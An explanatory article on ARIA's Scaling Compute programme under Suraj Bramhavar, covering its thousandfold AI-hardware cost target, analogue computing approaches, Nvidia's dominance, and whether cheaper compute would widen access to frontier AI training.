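# Suraj Bramhavar on the cost of AI compute, Nvidia's dominance and access to AI training

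## Bramhavar, ARIA and the thousandfold target

Suraj Bramhavar is an electrical engineer who designed and directs Scaling Compute, a British research programme that aims to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper. The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. Bramhavar argues that the cost of computing power now determines who can do leading AI research, and he hopes to lower that cost with kinds of hardware that the industry has mostly passed over. People disagree about whether cheaper hardware would open up the field and how it would affect plans to control AI through the supply of chips.

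*Compute* is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. *Training* sets a model's internal values by repeated calculation on data. Its first and usually largest stage is pre-training. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce answers. Training and inference happen mostly on *accelerators*, chips built for AI calculations, of which Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. *Leading-edge fabrication* is making chips with the newest processes, which very few plants can do.

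Before joining ARIA, Bramhavar worked at Intel, where he helped turn silicon photonics, which moves data as light, from a research effort into a business worth more than $1bn. He then did research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and spun out a company, Sync Computing, which helps customers use cloud computing more efficiently. ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023) lists him in a founding group of eight, chosen from nearly 400 applicants. In ARIA's *Term-limited by design*, he says that running a start-up showed him the trade-offs between long-term impact and near-term profit, and that ARIA offered more creative freedom.

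ARIA resembles DARPA, the American defence research agency. It began work in 2023 with £800m of backing, and the June 2025 Spending Review gave it at least £1bn to grow. Its programme directors have unusual power. Each sets a technical goal, picks the teams, and can cut projects or move money between them. Directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, because ARIA thinks a deadline makes people decisive. The short term also means that a director who sets a target for the next decade will probably have left before anyone can tell whether it was a good one.

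### What the £4.4m pays for

ARIA launched the programme in March 2024 with a call for proposals, *Scaling compute* (2024). The programme was meant to show that it is possible to cut the hardware costs of training large AI models by a factor of more than 1,000 without relying primarily on leading-edge fabrication.

ARIA took the starting figure for its thousandfold cost cut from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how fast hardware trains or runs specified AI models. In ARIA's example, 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs trained the benchmark's GPT workload to the required quality in 58.3 minutes. ARIA put the total cost, operating plus capital, at £4.4m, which a thousandfold cut would reduce to £4,400.

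ARIA's text does not divide the £4.4m between operating and capital cost, but nearly all of it must be the price of the machine rather than of an hour's training. Running 512 chips for 58.3 minutes takes about 500 GPU-hours. An H100 draws at most around 700 watts, so the chips use some 350 kilowatt-hours, or less than £100 of electricity at 25p a unit. Renting the same chips at, say, £2 an hour each would cost about £1,000 for the run, which is already well below a target of £4,400 per run. ARIA wants a machine that does the work of 512 H100s and costs about £4,400, half the price of a single H100 on ARIA's own figures.

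Those figures are low, though. Dividing £4.4m by 512 gives about £8,600 per chip, whereas the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics, reporting on the call, gave a selling price of up to $40,000. ARIA does not explain the gap. Possibly it counted something closer to manufacturing cost than purchase price, since it asked the funded teams to estimate the manufacturing and energy costs of their own designs. If so, the thousandfold comparison leaves out the seller's margin and does not show how much a customer would save. ARIA does acknowledge that the sum excludes network switch chips, optical cables, cooling and other items, and so underestimates real-world costs.

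The benchmark run also uses far less computing than training a leading model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 took 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and more than $100m, according to Data Center Dynamics. Running those chips for just one day would take 600,000 GPU-hours, over a thousand times the MLPerf run. The benchmark has changed since 2024, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) includes a workload based on the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. The cloud company CoreWeave brought it to its target quality in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB300 GPUs. With 2,048 chips it took 5.54 minutes, so using four times as many chips made training about 2.7 times as fast. Full pre-training of a model that size takes weeks. Cheap machines that pass the benchmark would still have to work together in very large numbers, and connecting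 the chips would become a large part of the difficulty and the cost.

### Computing with currents

Bramhavar's (2023) case for a thousandfold cost reduction, in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, starts from the observation that natural systems process information far more efficiently than computers do. They typically do not separate memory from computation, they tolerate noise instead of requiring exact ones and zeros, and they don't run in steps set by a clock. He proposed hardware that copies all three features for a few mathematical operations that AI uses heavily.

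The main one is matrix multiplication, on which all current AI accelerators depend, and his example needs only school physics. Put a voltage across a resistor, and the current equals the voltage times the resistor's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. This is Ohm's law, and it performs a multiplication. Join several resistors to one wire and their currents add up on it, by Kirchhoff's law. With conductances *G* and voltages *V*, the current on wire *i* is

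*I*ᵢ = *G*ᵢ₁*V*₁ + *G*ᵢ₂*V*₂ + …

which is exactly one entry in the product of a matrix and a list of numbers. If the conductances are 3 and 4 and the voltages 1 and 2, the wire carries 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 units. A grid of such wires does the whole multiplication at once. The matrix also stays put, because the resistors themselves store it, whereas a digital chip spends much of its time and energy fetching numbers from memory.

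The drawback is limited precision. If both resistors are two per cent too conductive, the wire carries 11.22 units, and electrical noise adds further error. A digital circuit gives 11 every time. Bramhavar cited proposals with projected efficiency gains of more than a thousandfold. He conceded that their precision is limited, but said designers of digital accelerators had recently found that AI models need less precision than people had assumed.

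That answer is stronger for inference than for training. The digital chip he cited in support is an inference chip, and so is one of the two designs behind the thousandfold projection. Training is more sensitive to error because it builds a model through a huge number of small corrections, and an error larger than a correction can overwhelm it. Bramhavar acknowledged a broader difficulty in 2024, telling Dina Genkina on the IEEE Spectrum podcast *Fixing the Future* that engineers who leave digital logic behind spend so much effort fighting noise that in most cases they lose whatever they had gained. He declined to pick a winning technology and expected any solution to combine changes to chips, networks and algorithms.

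That October, ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) announced 12 projects that reflect this spread. Eight involve new ways of computing. Fractile, a British start-up, is developing analogue arrays that multiply matrices inside memory, on the principle of the resistor grid. A Cornell University team is addressing the weak point directly by designing training algorithms that can run on low-precision analogue hardware. Normal Computing inverts matrices with networks of coupled oscillators. Inversion could make training methods practical that require too much computation on today's chips. ARIA wanted it to be accurate to within one per cent and to use a tenth of the time and a thousandth of the energy of the best alternative.

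Two more projects, at Alphawave Semi and the University of Oxford, are working on moving data between chips. The last two, one at the Belgian research centre imec and one shared by Imperial College London, Edinburgh and Cambridge, are building simulators. Unlike designers of digital chips, designers of unconventional hardware mostly can't use software to predict how a circuit will perform before they make it. ARIA favoured projects that use CMOS, the standard way of making chips, because existing factories could then produce the resulting hardware in volume.

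### From training to inference

Bramhavar's November 2023 thesis did not specify which AI workload to focus on. After consulting other researchers, he chose training and explained why in an update to the thesis. He wrote that training hardware was important because what AI can do depends on the ability to train models, and underserved because most AI hardware research already went into inference.

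Within a year of the launch, the choice looked less clear. In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) pointed to new OpenAI models that got better results through repeated inference, which made ever larger pre-training less important, and to cheaper training methods from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. He admitted that the programme had failed to specify or predict that training would take three forms: pre-training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and repeated inference. Each makes different demands on hardware. He asked the funded teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical one, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, arguing that technical specifications always miss something and that cost is the biggest factor in whether a technology is adopted.

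Keeping the cost target meant tracking the price of commercial hardware. ARIA had advertised for a team to do this in June 2024, in a second call, *Scaling compute* (2024), with up to £1m on offer. *Scaling Compute* (2025), published that February, offered up to £2m for work on pre-training, fine-tuning and inference until September 2027. If commercial hardware became ten times cheaper by 2027, a design that reached the original £4,400 would beat the market by a factor of only a hundred. ARIA holds that the targets need constant recalibration, so the cost that the funded teams must reach falls as the industry improves.

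In February 2026 ARIA put £50m into the Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed for new AI hardware. A not-for-profit company, CommonAI, runs it and received an initial £16m. CommonAI (2026) justified the focus on inference by saying that it accounts for most computing cost and energy use. Two years earlier, Bramhavar had given the amount of research already going into inference as a reason to stay away from it. The two positions can be reconciled, because repeated inference had become a way of making models more capable, and the Lab gives start-ups an open system they otherwise lack for showing that their hardware works. Some of the funded work was also moving towards inference. Pratty (2026), in *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations*, describes Fractile as a maker of hardware and software for inference.

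The Lab works in racks, the cabinets of linked machines that fill a data centre. It plans a new one every six months, each containing one unproven technology, and runs real AI workloads on it to compare the whole system with commercial equipment. The reason for testing at this scale, as ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) explains, is that a gain in one component may vanish once memory, networking, software, power and cooling come into play. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* lists four clusters and their partners:

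| Cluster | Partner | What it tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quettaflop AI | Splitting a model into stages across cheap or older GPUs, like an assembly line |
| 2 | Callosum | Mixing different accelerators and giving each the work that suits it |
| 3 | Oriole Networks | Switching data between machines as light, within nanoseconds |
| 4 | Lumai | Doing the calculations themselves with light |

This differs considerably from the 2024 programme. ARIA's first call ruled out purely algorithmic advances that would mainly benefit commercially available hardware, and Cluster 1 comes close to that description. The change may be sensible, since older GPUs are far more plentiful than resistor-based training machines. But saving money through better use of Nvidia's older chips would do little to show whether new physics can cut costs a thousandfold. ARIA has also loosened its wording. The 2024 target concerned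 the hardware cost of *training* large models, but in September 2026 ARIA described it as the cost of *running* large-scale AI.

ARIA has not reported a cost reduction close to a thousandfold. Its September 2026 update gives no measured reduction and describes the first three clusters as tests in progress. The largest improvements claimed on the Lab's page are Lumai's, 90% less data-centre power and 50 times the processing speed, but the page presents these as a description of the company's technology, without Lab measurements. Even if the power figure is correct, it is a tenfold reduction in power use, not in total cost. Bramhavar told Genkina that the four-year programme should show a viable path, which others would then take up over a decade, and he never promised a finished machine within the four years.

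The funding has still grown. The University of Oxford's *New, ARIA-backed project aims to unlock radically cheaper AI hardware* gives the original award as £50m, and ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records that the Lab doubled the agency's investment. In June 2026 the government committed at least £20m more to the Lab.

Bramhavar is leaving ARIA. He joined in September 2023, and in late 2026 the programme's page, *Scaling Compute*, describes him as nearing the end of his term. ARIA is recruiting a director for the Lab and, separately, a new programme director for the wider field of nature-inspired computing. The research programme runs until autumn 2027.

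## Bramhavar's case on cost, supply and who gets to build AI

Bramhavar's economic argument starts from the observation that AI becomes more capable with more computing power. In ARIA's *Scaling compute in the age of AI + taking inspiration from nature* (2023), he said this had become clear just as fifty years of exponential improvement in computers were ending. He told Genkina the following year that he saw no sign of the costs coming down.

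Bramhavar said a world-class AI researcher has to choose between joining a very large technology company, which has the compute, and raising £100m from an investor. He said this determines who gets to do the work and what types of problem they take on. The first claim follows fairly directly from the cost, but the second needs evidence that researchers would choose different problems if they could afford to, and he gave no example of a problem that the large companies neglect.

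"Cost" here can mean the price of a fixed amount of computing or the total bill for a leading model. Bramhavar's case is much stronger for the total bill. On price, ARIA claimed in its 2024 programme text that, for the first time in history, more performance requires higher cost. That is roughly right for ordinary processors. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, puts the yearly gain in single-threaded performance at 52% in the 1980s and 3% by 2018. But designers responded with specialised chips, which have kept improving. In *Jensen Huang*, a 2026 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive agreed that better transistors now add only about 25% a year. He also said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were up to 50 times as energy-efficient as the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, because Nvidia's engineers had redesigned chips, networks and software together.

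AI's demand for compute has grown faster still. Slides from a 2026 Stanford workshop put its growth at fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs. If GPUs double in speed each year, then after three years developers will want 64 times as much computing from chips that are eight times as fast, so they must buy eight times as many or run them for longer. Scarcity can also keep old chips expensive. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, explained in another of Dwarkesh Patel's interviews why an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier.

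Bramhavar's £100m figure now looks low. The largest clusters exceed 100,000 accelerators, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). A server product manager told NDTV that a full Nvidia rack costs $5m to $5.5m. If each rack holds 72 GPUs, as in Nvidia's NVL72 design, 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks and cost about $7bn, excluding buildings and electricity. A training run that occupied such a cluster for three months of a four-year working life would account for more than $400m of the hardware cost.

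A laboratory also has to pay for failed experiments, staff and inference. Huang told Patel he had been wrong to assume that AI laboratories could raise money from venture capitalists "like all companies do". He now thinks no venture capitalist would have put $5bn to $10bn into a laboratory in the hope that it became Anthropic. Google and Amazon did invest heavily in Anthropic, which used their compute in return. Nvidia has since made reported investments of up to $30bn in OpenAI and $10bn in Anthropic. Bramhavar's two options therefore partly overlap, because researchers who leave a large technology company to found a leading laboratory are likely to raise money from a large technology company.

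DeepSeek trained strong models cheaply, which is a possible counterexample to Bramhavar's case. He accepted in 2025 that it showed how much a concentrated group of very talented people could achieve, but he thought many popular reports had got the size of the savings wrong.

### Chips and algorithms that fit each other

His other argument is technological. He told Genkina that AI rests on a very narrow set of algorithms and an even narrower set of hardware. He said this combination had scaled "phenomenally well" and could probably scale further, but was showing strain in its cost, energy use and supply chain, with buyers struggling to get GPUs. He added that its success had led people to overlook alternatives.

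Bramhavar described a "chicken and egg problem" in which researchers write algorithms that run well on the chips they have, while chip designers build for current algorithms. His example was backpropagation, which developers use to train nearly all current AI models.

A model contains a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which Bramhavar compared to knobs. A model with just two weights might multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. If the right answer is 5, the output is 1 too high, and backpropagation works backwards from that error to find how much each weight affects it. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by twice the increase, because that weight multiplies 2. A small increase in the first raises the output by three times the increase, because the change is then multiplied by 3. Training therefore lowers the first weight slightly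 more than the second, say to 1.97 and 2.98, which reduces the output to about 5.87. It then repeats the process.

Real models hold their weights in matrices, so these steps become matrix multiplications. Each layer needs one to run forwards, one to carry the error back and one to work out the corrections. The entries in a matrix product don't depend on each other, so a GPU can calculate thousands at once. Bramhavar thinks this is part of why backpropagation has succeeded.

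Analogue hardware is less precise, so it suits backpropagation less well. Bramhavar's programme thesis pointed instead to training methods that use a physical system's tendency to settle into a low-energy state. In one of them, equilibrium propagation, the system settles once, then again with its output nudged towards the right answer. The difference between the two states at each connection gives the correction, so the physical process replaces the backward calculation. Bramhavar conceded that none of the alternatives works as well as backpropagation. When he wrote the thesis, nobody had shown that they could train large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

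He also sees a mismatch in how computers use noise. Engineers work hard to remove noise from digital chips, but randomness is central to image generators such as Stable Diffusion, so programmers put it back with a random number generator.

More recent evidence suggests that models and chips shape each other. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that DeepSeek tailored its model's "experts", the sub-networks that share the work, to Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) struggle to run the model. At an event reported in the Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026), the computer architect David Patterson raised the idea that separate teams had arrived at similar AI chips by "convergent evolution". Nvidia's Bill Dally and Google's Norm Jouppi agreed that AI needs fast matrix multiplication, memory and connections, although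 Dally thought differences in number formats and networking still mattered.

This supports Bramhavar's view that the range of hardware is narrow, but it is weaker evidence that better hardware is possible. The teams may all have been following the same algorithm, as he suggests, or they may have found a design that is hard to beat. Nobody can tell which without building the alternatives, and that is a reasonable argument for a publicly funded programme even if most of its projects fail.

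Huang thinks the GPU keeps AI from becoming too narrow. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI consists largely of predictable matrix multiplications, for which TPUs are better optimised, Huang replied that researchers keep inventing new model designs and need a chip that can run whatever they think of. This is a good argument for GPUs over more specialised digital chips, but a weaker answer to Bramhavar, whose neglected options depend on noisy or analogue hardware. A GPU can simulate such hardware, but without the savings that would make the hardware worth using.

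### Closed systems

Bramhavar criticises how the industry builds its systems but doesn't single out a company. ARIA quotes him as saying that most of the industry seeks performance through "tighter integration of proprietary (and largely homogeneous) systems". On the same page, ARIA comments on market power in its own voice, blaming "the dominance of large, closed systems" for start-ups' lack of an open test platform.

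He does not name Nvidia in that statement, the Spectrum interview, his thesis, his 2025 article or his remarks to ARIA about his term there. ARIA's September 2026 article on his conversation with Sarah Hunter, an ARIA board member, and Danyal Akarca, a founder of Callosum, does not mention the company either. Blunter criticism has come from people at two companies that have an interest in weakening Nvidia. Fractile, which the programme funds, complained that nearly all existing hardware came from "a single company", according to UKTN's *UK AI chip startup emerges from stealth with £12m* (2024). An architect at the chip company Tenstorrent attacked "closed, vertically integrated stacks" in a statement supporting the Scaling Inference Lab.

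A closed system can shut out new suppliers even when no company dominates the market. If five companies each sold complete machines of their own design, a start-up with a better networking chip might have to build a whole machine or persuade one of the five to adopt its chip. Bramhavar proposes combining low-power chips with new networking and software, all with open-source interfaces and rapid iteration. He believes costs would fall much faster this way.

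Callosum's software, for example, can combine chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and start-ups such as Cerebras in one system, according to Fortune (2026). Customers can still use Nvidia's chips without depending on them for everything.

Tight integration, however, may be why the existing systems perform so well. "The product is the whole system," Dally said at the Computer History Museum event, where he and Jouppi suggested that experience running such systems gives large companies an advantage. Huang likewise credits Nvidia's gains to its ability to change processors, networks and software at the same time. Open interfaces let many companies improve their own parts, but they make it harder to change several parts at once. Bramhavar also expects the big gains to come from whole systems, but he disagrees with Nvidia about whether one company has to control them.

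### Nvidia's hold

Huang told Patel that Nvidia's share was growing, without giving a figure. He attributed its position mainly to CUDA, the software platform for programming its chips. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use and every major cloud offers them, so a developer who writes for CUDA can run the code almost anywhere. Nvidia also sends engineers to the leading laboratories, where, Huang said, they often make a model run twice as fast. City AM's *Fractile vs Nvidia* similarly describes Nvidia as the default for most companies because it is the easiest and most reliable choice, though not necessarily the cheapest.

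Patel doubted that CUDA locks in Nvidia's most important customers. He said five large cloud companies provide about 60% of Nvidia's revenue and can afford to write their own software. Huang answered that most of that hardware serves the cloud companies' outside customers, who want Nvidia. Patel countered that many of those customers are laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can also get other chips to work. Patel seems to be right about this, since Anthropic already runs its models on three kinds of chip.

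Nvidia's advantage in supply may be harder to overcome. It designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Patel cited almost $100bn in purchase commitments from Nvidia's filings, and a SemiAnalysis report that they would reach $250bn. Huang said that suppliers expand their factories for Nvidia because they know it can sell what they make. A newcomer can't give suppliers that assurance. But even Nvidia has to wait for supply. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI chips would take 60% of the capacity of TSMC's N3 process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Huang acknowledged a shortage of GPUs but said that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years.

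This gives Bramhavar an argument that doesn't depend on a thousandfold saving. Hardware that older factories could make would add to the world's supply of compute even if it were only as good value as Nvidia's, because making it would not use the same scarce factory capacity.

Eliminating Nvidia's profits, by contrast, would achieve only a small part of the thousandfold cost reduction that Bramhavar wants. Patel put the company's margin at over 70%. At 70%, a machine that sells for $100 costs Nvidia $30 to produce, so if competition eliminated the whole margin, the price would fall by a factor of 3.3. Some of the remaining $30 is profit for Nvidia's suppliers, but most of the thousandfold reduction would still have to come from better technology.

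Electricity limits everyone in the market. The audience at the Computer History Museum overwhelmingly chose energy as the biggest bottleneck for AI, and the speakers largely agreed. Huang worries more about energy than chips because new energy supply takes longer to build. Shilov reports that power and cooling limits are already forcing the largest clusters to spread across several data centres. But in a 2025 essay listed in Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory*, Ho and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck in America than people think.

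The electricity bill is fairly small, less than a tenth of the rental cost in the benchmark example above. A site's fixed power supply matters more because it limits how many chips the site can run. Low-power chips would get more computing out of the same site, which supports Bramhavar's emphasis on them. However, they would have to beat Nvidia on output per watt, where Huang claims its systems already lead.

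### Chips from the largest buyers

Nvidia's main competition now comes from its customers. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them, as Peake recounts. Anthropic also runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) presents Microsoft's latest chip as a step towards more accessible and affordable AI. OpenAI is developing its own accelerator and has a large supply deal with AMD.

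Huang dismissed much of this. He told Patel that Anthropic is "a unique instance, not a trend", and that TPUs and Trainium would not be growing at all without it. He exaggerates, because Google relies on TPUs for most of its own computing. But his point about outside demand has some merit, because if one laboratory accounts for most of it, the market for these chips is less open than it appears from their numbers.

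He also questioned how much buyers save with custom chips. Companies that help design them, such as Broadcom, earn margins of about 65%, he said, compared with Nvidia's 70%. At those margins, a chip that costs $30 to make sells for about $86 through such a company and $100 from Nvidia. A buyer therefore loses money by switching unless the custom chip delivers at least 86% of the performance of an Nvidia chip with the same production cost. A company that could design the whole chip itself and avoid that margin would break even at 30%. Huang says that nobody can show better performance for the total cost than Nvidia, and he challenged Google and Amazon to enter their chips in InferenceMAX, a public benchmark. Until they do, outsiders can't easily check his claim or theirs.

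Custom chips do little to resolve Bramhavar's objection. Like Nvidia's chips, they are proprietary and depend on advanced factories and memory. Only a company with an enormous computing bill can justify designing one. Google and Amazon rent theirs to outsiders, but a researcher who builds on Google's TPUs depends on a company that also competes with its customers in AI models.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to spread compute, because it does not want a few giant customers to control its market. Dylan Patel says it has put $2bn into CoreWeave, and Huang said that CoreWeave and other new cloud companies would not exist without Nvidia's support. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Patel describes this as an attempt to engineer "a multipolar world". Huang also says that Nvidia does not auction scarce chips to the highest bidder, and will sell a customer anything from one graphics card to $100bn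 of equipment. If the largest companies' in-house chips displaced Nvidia, researchers outside those companies could find compute harder to get.

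## Whether cheaper hardware would widen access to frontier training

ARIA expects its programme to "improve access to a critical technology", and simple arithmetic supports this. If a training run that costs £100m today became a thousand times cheaper, it would cost £100,000, which a university group could pay from a research grant. Developers also need compute for experiments and failed attempts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. On that estimate, the group would need at most £400,000, which a grant could still cover.

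Training costs have fallen this far before. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that sorts photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the general process with a formula:

*performance* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*investment*))

Here *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations, and improves as hardware gets cheaper. *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Improving either has two results. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys more performance, for the richest developers too.

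If hardware became a thousand times cheaper, a university group could spend £100,000 on a training run that used to cost £100m. But a company that still spent £100m would get 1,000 times as much compute as before, and could train a model that was previously out of everyone's reach. The university group would still lack access to frontier training, which means training at or near the highest capability of the day, because its budget would buy only a thousandth of the company's compute.

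Many uses need only a fixed level of capability. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model of the same period. They also expect small groups to explore a wider range of uses than companies do, which somewhat supports Bramhavar's claim that cost shapes which problems researchers choose.

### How long a thousandfold gain would last

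Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in about 4.3 years, or between 3.9 and 5 years using Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. In practice, the leading laboratories would buy the cheap hardware too, but even if it appeared overnight and they ignored it, the university group would match them at first and be a thousandfold behind again a little over four years later.

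Growth in frontier training compute could slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and it expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. The total computing power of new AI chips is also growing by only 2.5 times a year, and the leading laboratories can't take a rising share of it forever. If frontier training compute grew at that rate, a thousandfold gain would equal 7.5 years of growth.

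The new hardware would also arrive gradually. If a thousandfold improvement took ten years to reach the market, the price of compute would roughly halve each year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of existing AI chips improves by 49% a year, which would make them 54 times better after ten years. The new hardware would then offer about 19 times as much performance per dollar as they do, or more if its designers had kept raising their target, as ARIA wants. A 19-fold advantage would be a very large commercial success, but frontier training compute grows by more than that in two years.

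Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that small developers will catch up anyway, because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. In their model, developers with a constant budget eventually approach the performance of those whose spending grows exponentially, because better hardware and algorithms help both and the leaders have less left to gain.

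Suppose, for example, that every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of a model's avoidable errors, and that a leader has 1,000 times the compute of a small developer. If the small developer's model makes 100 avoidable errors, the leader's makes about 34, a gap of 66. If compute became 1,000 times cheaper for both, the small developer's model would make about 34 errors and the leader's about 12, reducing the gap to 22.

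However, the leader's model still makes about a third as many errors as the rival model, and in some work that ratio matters more than the gap. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps will complete a 200-step task without a mistake about 13% of the time, compared with 51% for a model that goes wrong on 0.34% of steps. Pilz and colleagues add that in zero-sum fields such as financial trading, a slightly better model may take most of the rewards. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up to the *Meek Models* paper, describes the original result as holding for a few common measures, namely prediction error and benchmarks whose scores level off. Cheaper hardware would probably let small developers catch up in tasks that models can already do nearly perfectly, but they could remain well behind in long or competitive tasks.

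### The costs that would remain

The £100,000 figure assumes that compute is the whole cost. Cottier and colleagues broke down the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–64%, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. If hardware is a share *h* of the total and becomes a thousand times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − *h* + *h*/1,000)

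With *h* at 60%, that is 2.5, so a project that cost £100m would still cost about £40m. Even free hardware would hardly reduce the bill further.

More recent spending figures are similar. Epoch AI compiled 2025 spending by Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from press reports and stock-market filings. Anthropic spent about $4.1bn on compute for research and training, $2.7bn on inference, and $2.9bn on staff and everything else. The table leaves out inference because a group that only wants to train a model does not need to serve millions of customers.

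| Developer | Compute as share of cost | Fall in total cost if compute is 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models (Cottier and colleagues) | 47–64% (hardware only) | 1.9–2.8 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 59% | 2.4 times |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 51% | 2.1 times |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 60% | 2.5 times |

For the three companies, this overstates the savings from cheaper hardware, because the price of compute also covers buildings, electricity and other costs. Servers make up 60% of the annual cost of a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If only the servers became cheaper, Anthropic's total in the table would fall by a factor of about 1.5. Chips that used much less power would also save on buildings and electricity, so the factor would probably be between 1.5 and 2.4.

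The saving could be much larger for a university, which already pays its researchers, and pays them much less than the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues took as typical at the leading laboratories. A team repeating a known method also needs fewer people than the team that invented it. Compute may be nearly all of such a group's extra cost, in which case its saving would be close to the full thousandfold. The 2.5-fold figure applies to someone who wants to build a rival to Anthropic and must hire from the same small pool of people.

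Someone must also own the machines. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800m to buy, although the final training run cost only about $40m, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value it used up. At a thousandth of the price, the cluster would cost $800,000 and the run $40,000. A group that could afford the run but not the cluster would have to rent or share one.

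Training data might limit the largest spenders most. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per model weight, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies it to DeepSeek-V3. Compute rises with model size multiplied by the amount of data, so under this rule a developer with 1,000 times the compute would train a model about 32 times as large on about 32 times as much text. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, so its scaled-up equivalent would need more than 470 trillion. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026. A shortage would weaken the performance effect and help smaller developers catch up, unless the leaders had private data or used their extra compute to generate more data.

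The companies that already buy the most compute would probably buy the new machines first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895bn, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The company told investors that compute bought at short notice costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A university with a three-year grant can't sign contracts on that scale. A manufacturer with limited output has little reason to sell at a thousandth of the usual price when large companies would pay far more, so cheaper production would lower prices only once supply had caught up with demand.

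### What happened after DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the closest thing to a real test of whether cheaper hardware would widen access. It cut training costs through better algorithms and engineering rather than new chips, but both have the same kind of effect in the formula above.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576m at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on chips with better networking, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), so DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many. This is a large saving, but frontier training compute grows by the same factor in only a year and a half. DeepSeek's figure is also consistent with what researchers already knew about the cost of training, since the standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predict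 about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of this design.

News reports often treated the $5.6m as the cost of creating the model, although DeepSeek had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6bn, and that operating them cost another $944m. DeepSeek shared the servers with its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, and also used them for inference and other research, so only part of that money went on V3. This is probably the confusion that Bramhavar objected to in February 2025. He concluded that his programme's hardware should either add to such advances in algorithms or make new kinds of algorithm possible.

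*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's own researchers, claims that designing software and hardware together lets smaller teams compete on more equal terms. But DeepSeek's team had rare skills and the use of 2,048 GPUs for almost two months. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* judged that only three to five other laboratories had carried out many of the same optimisations well. A lower price would also not have solved the problem that DeepSeek's chief executive described, which was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. He said that money had never been a problem for the company.

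Well-funded companies below the top tier have come closest to the frontier. Z.ai spent $183m on research and training compute in the first half of 2025. At that rate, its annual spending would be about 9% of Anthropic's. By October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run) on a measure of cybersecurity ability. It matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is good evidence that a company can stay near the frontier on a much smaller budget, but hundreds of millions of dollars a year is still far more than a university group has.

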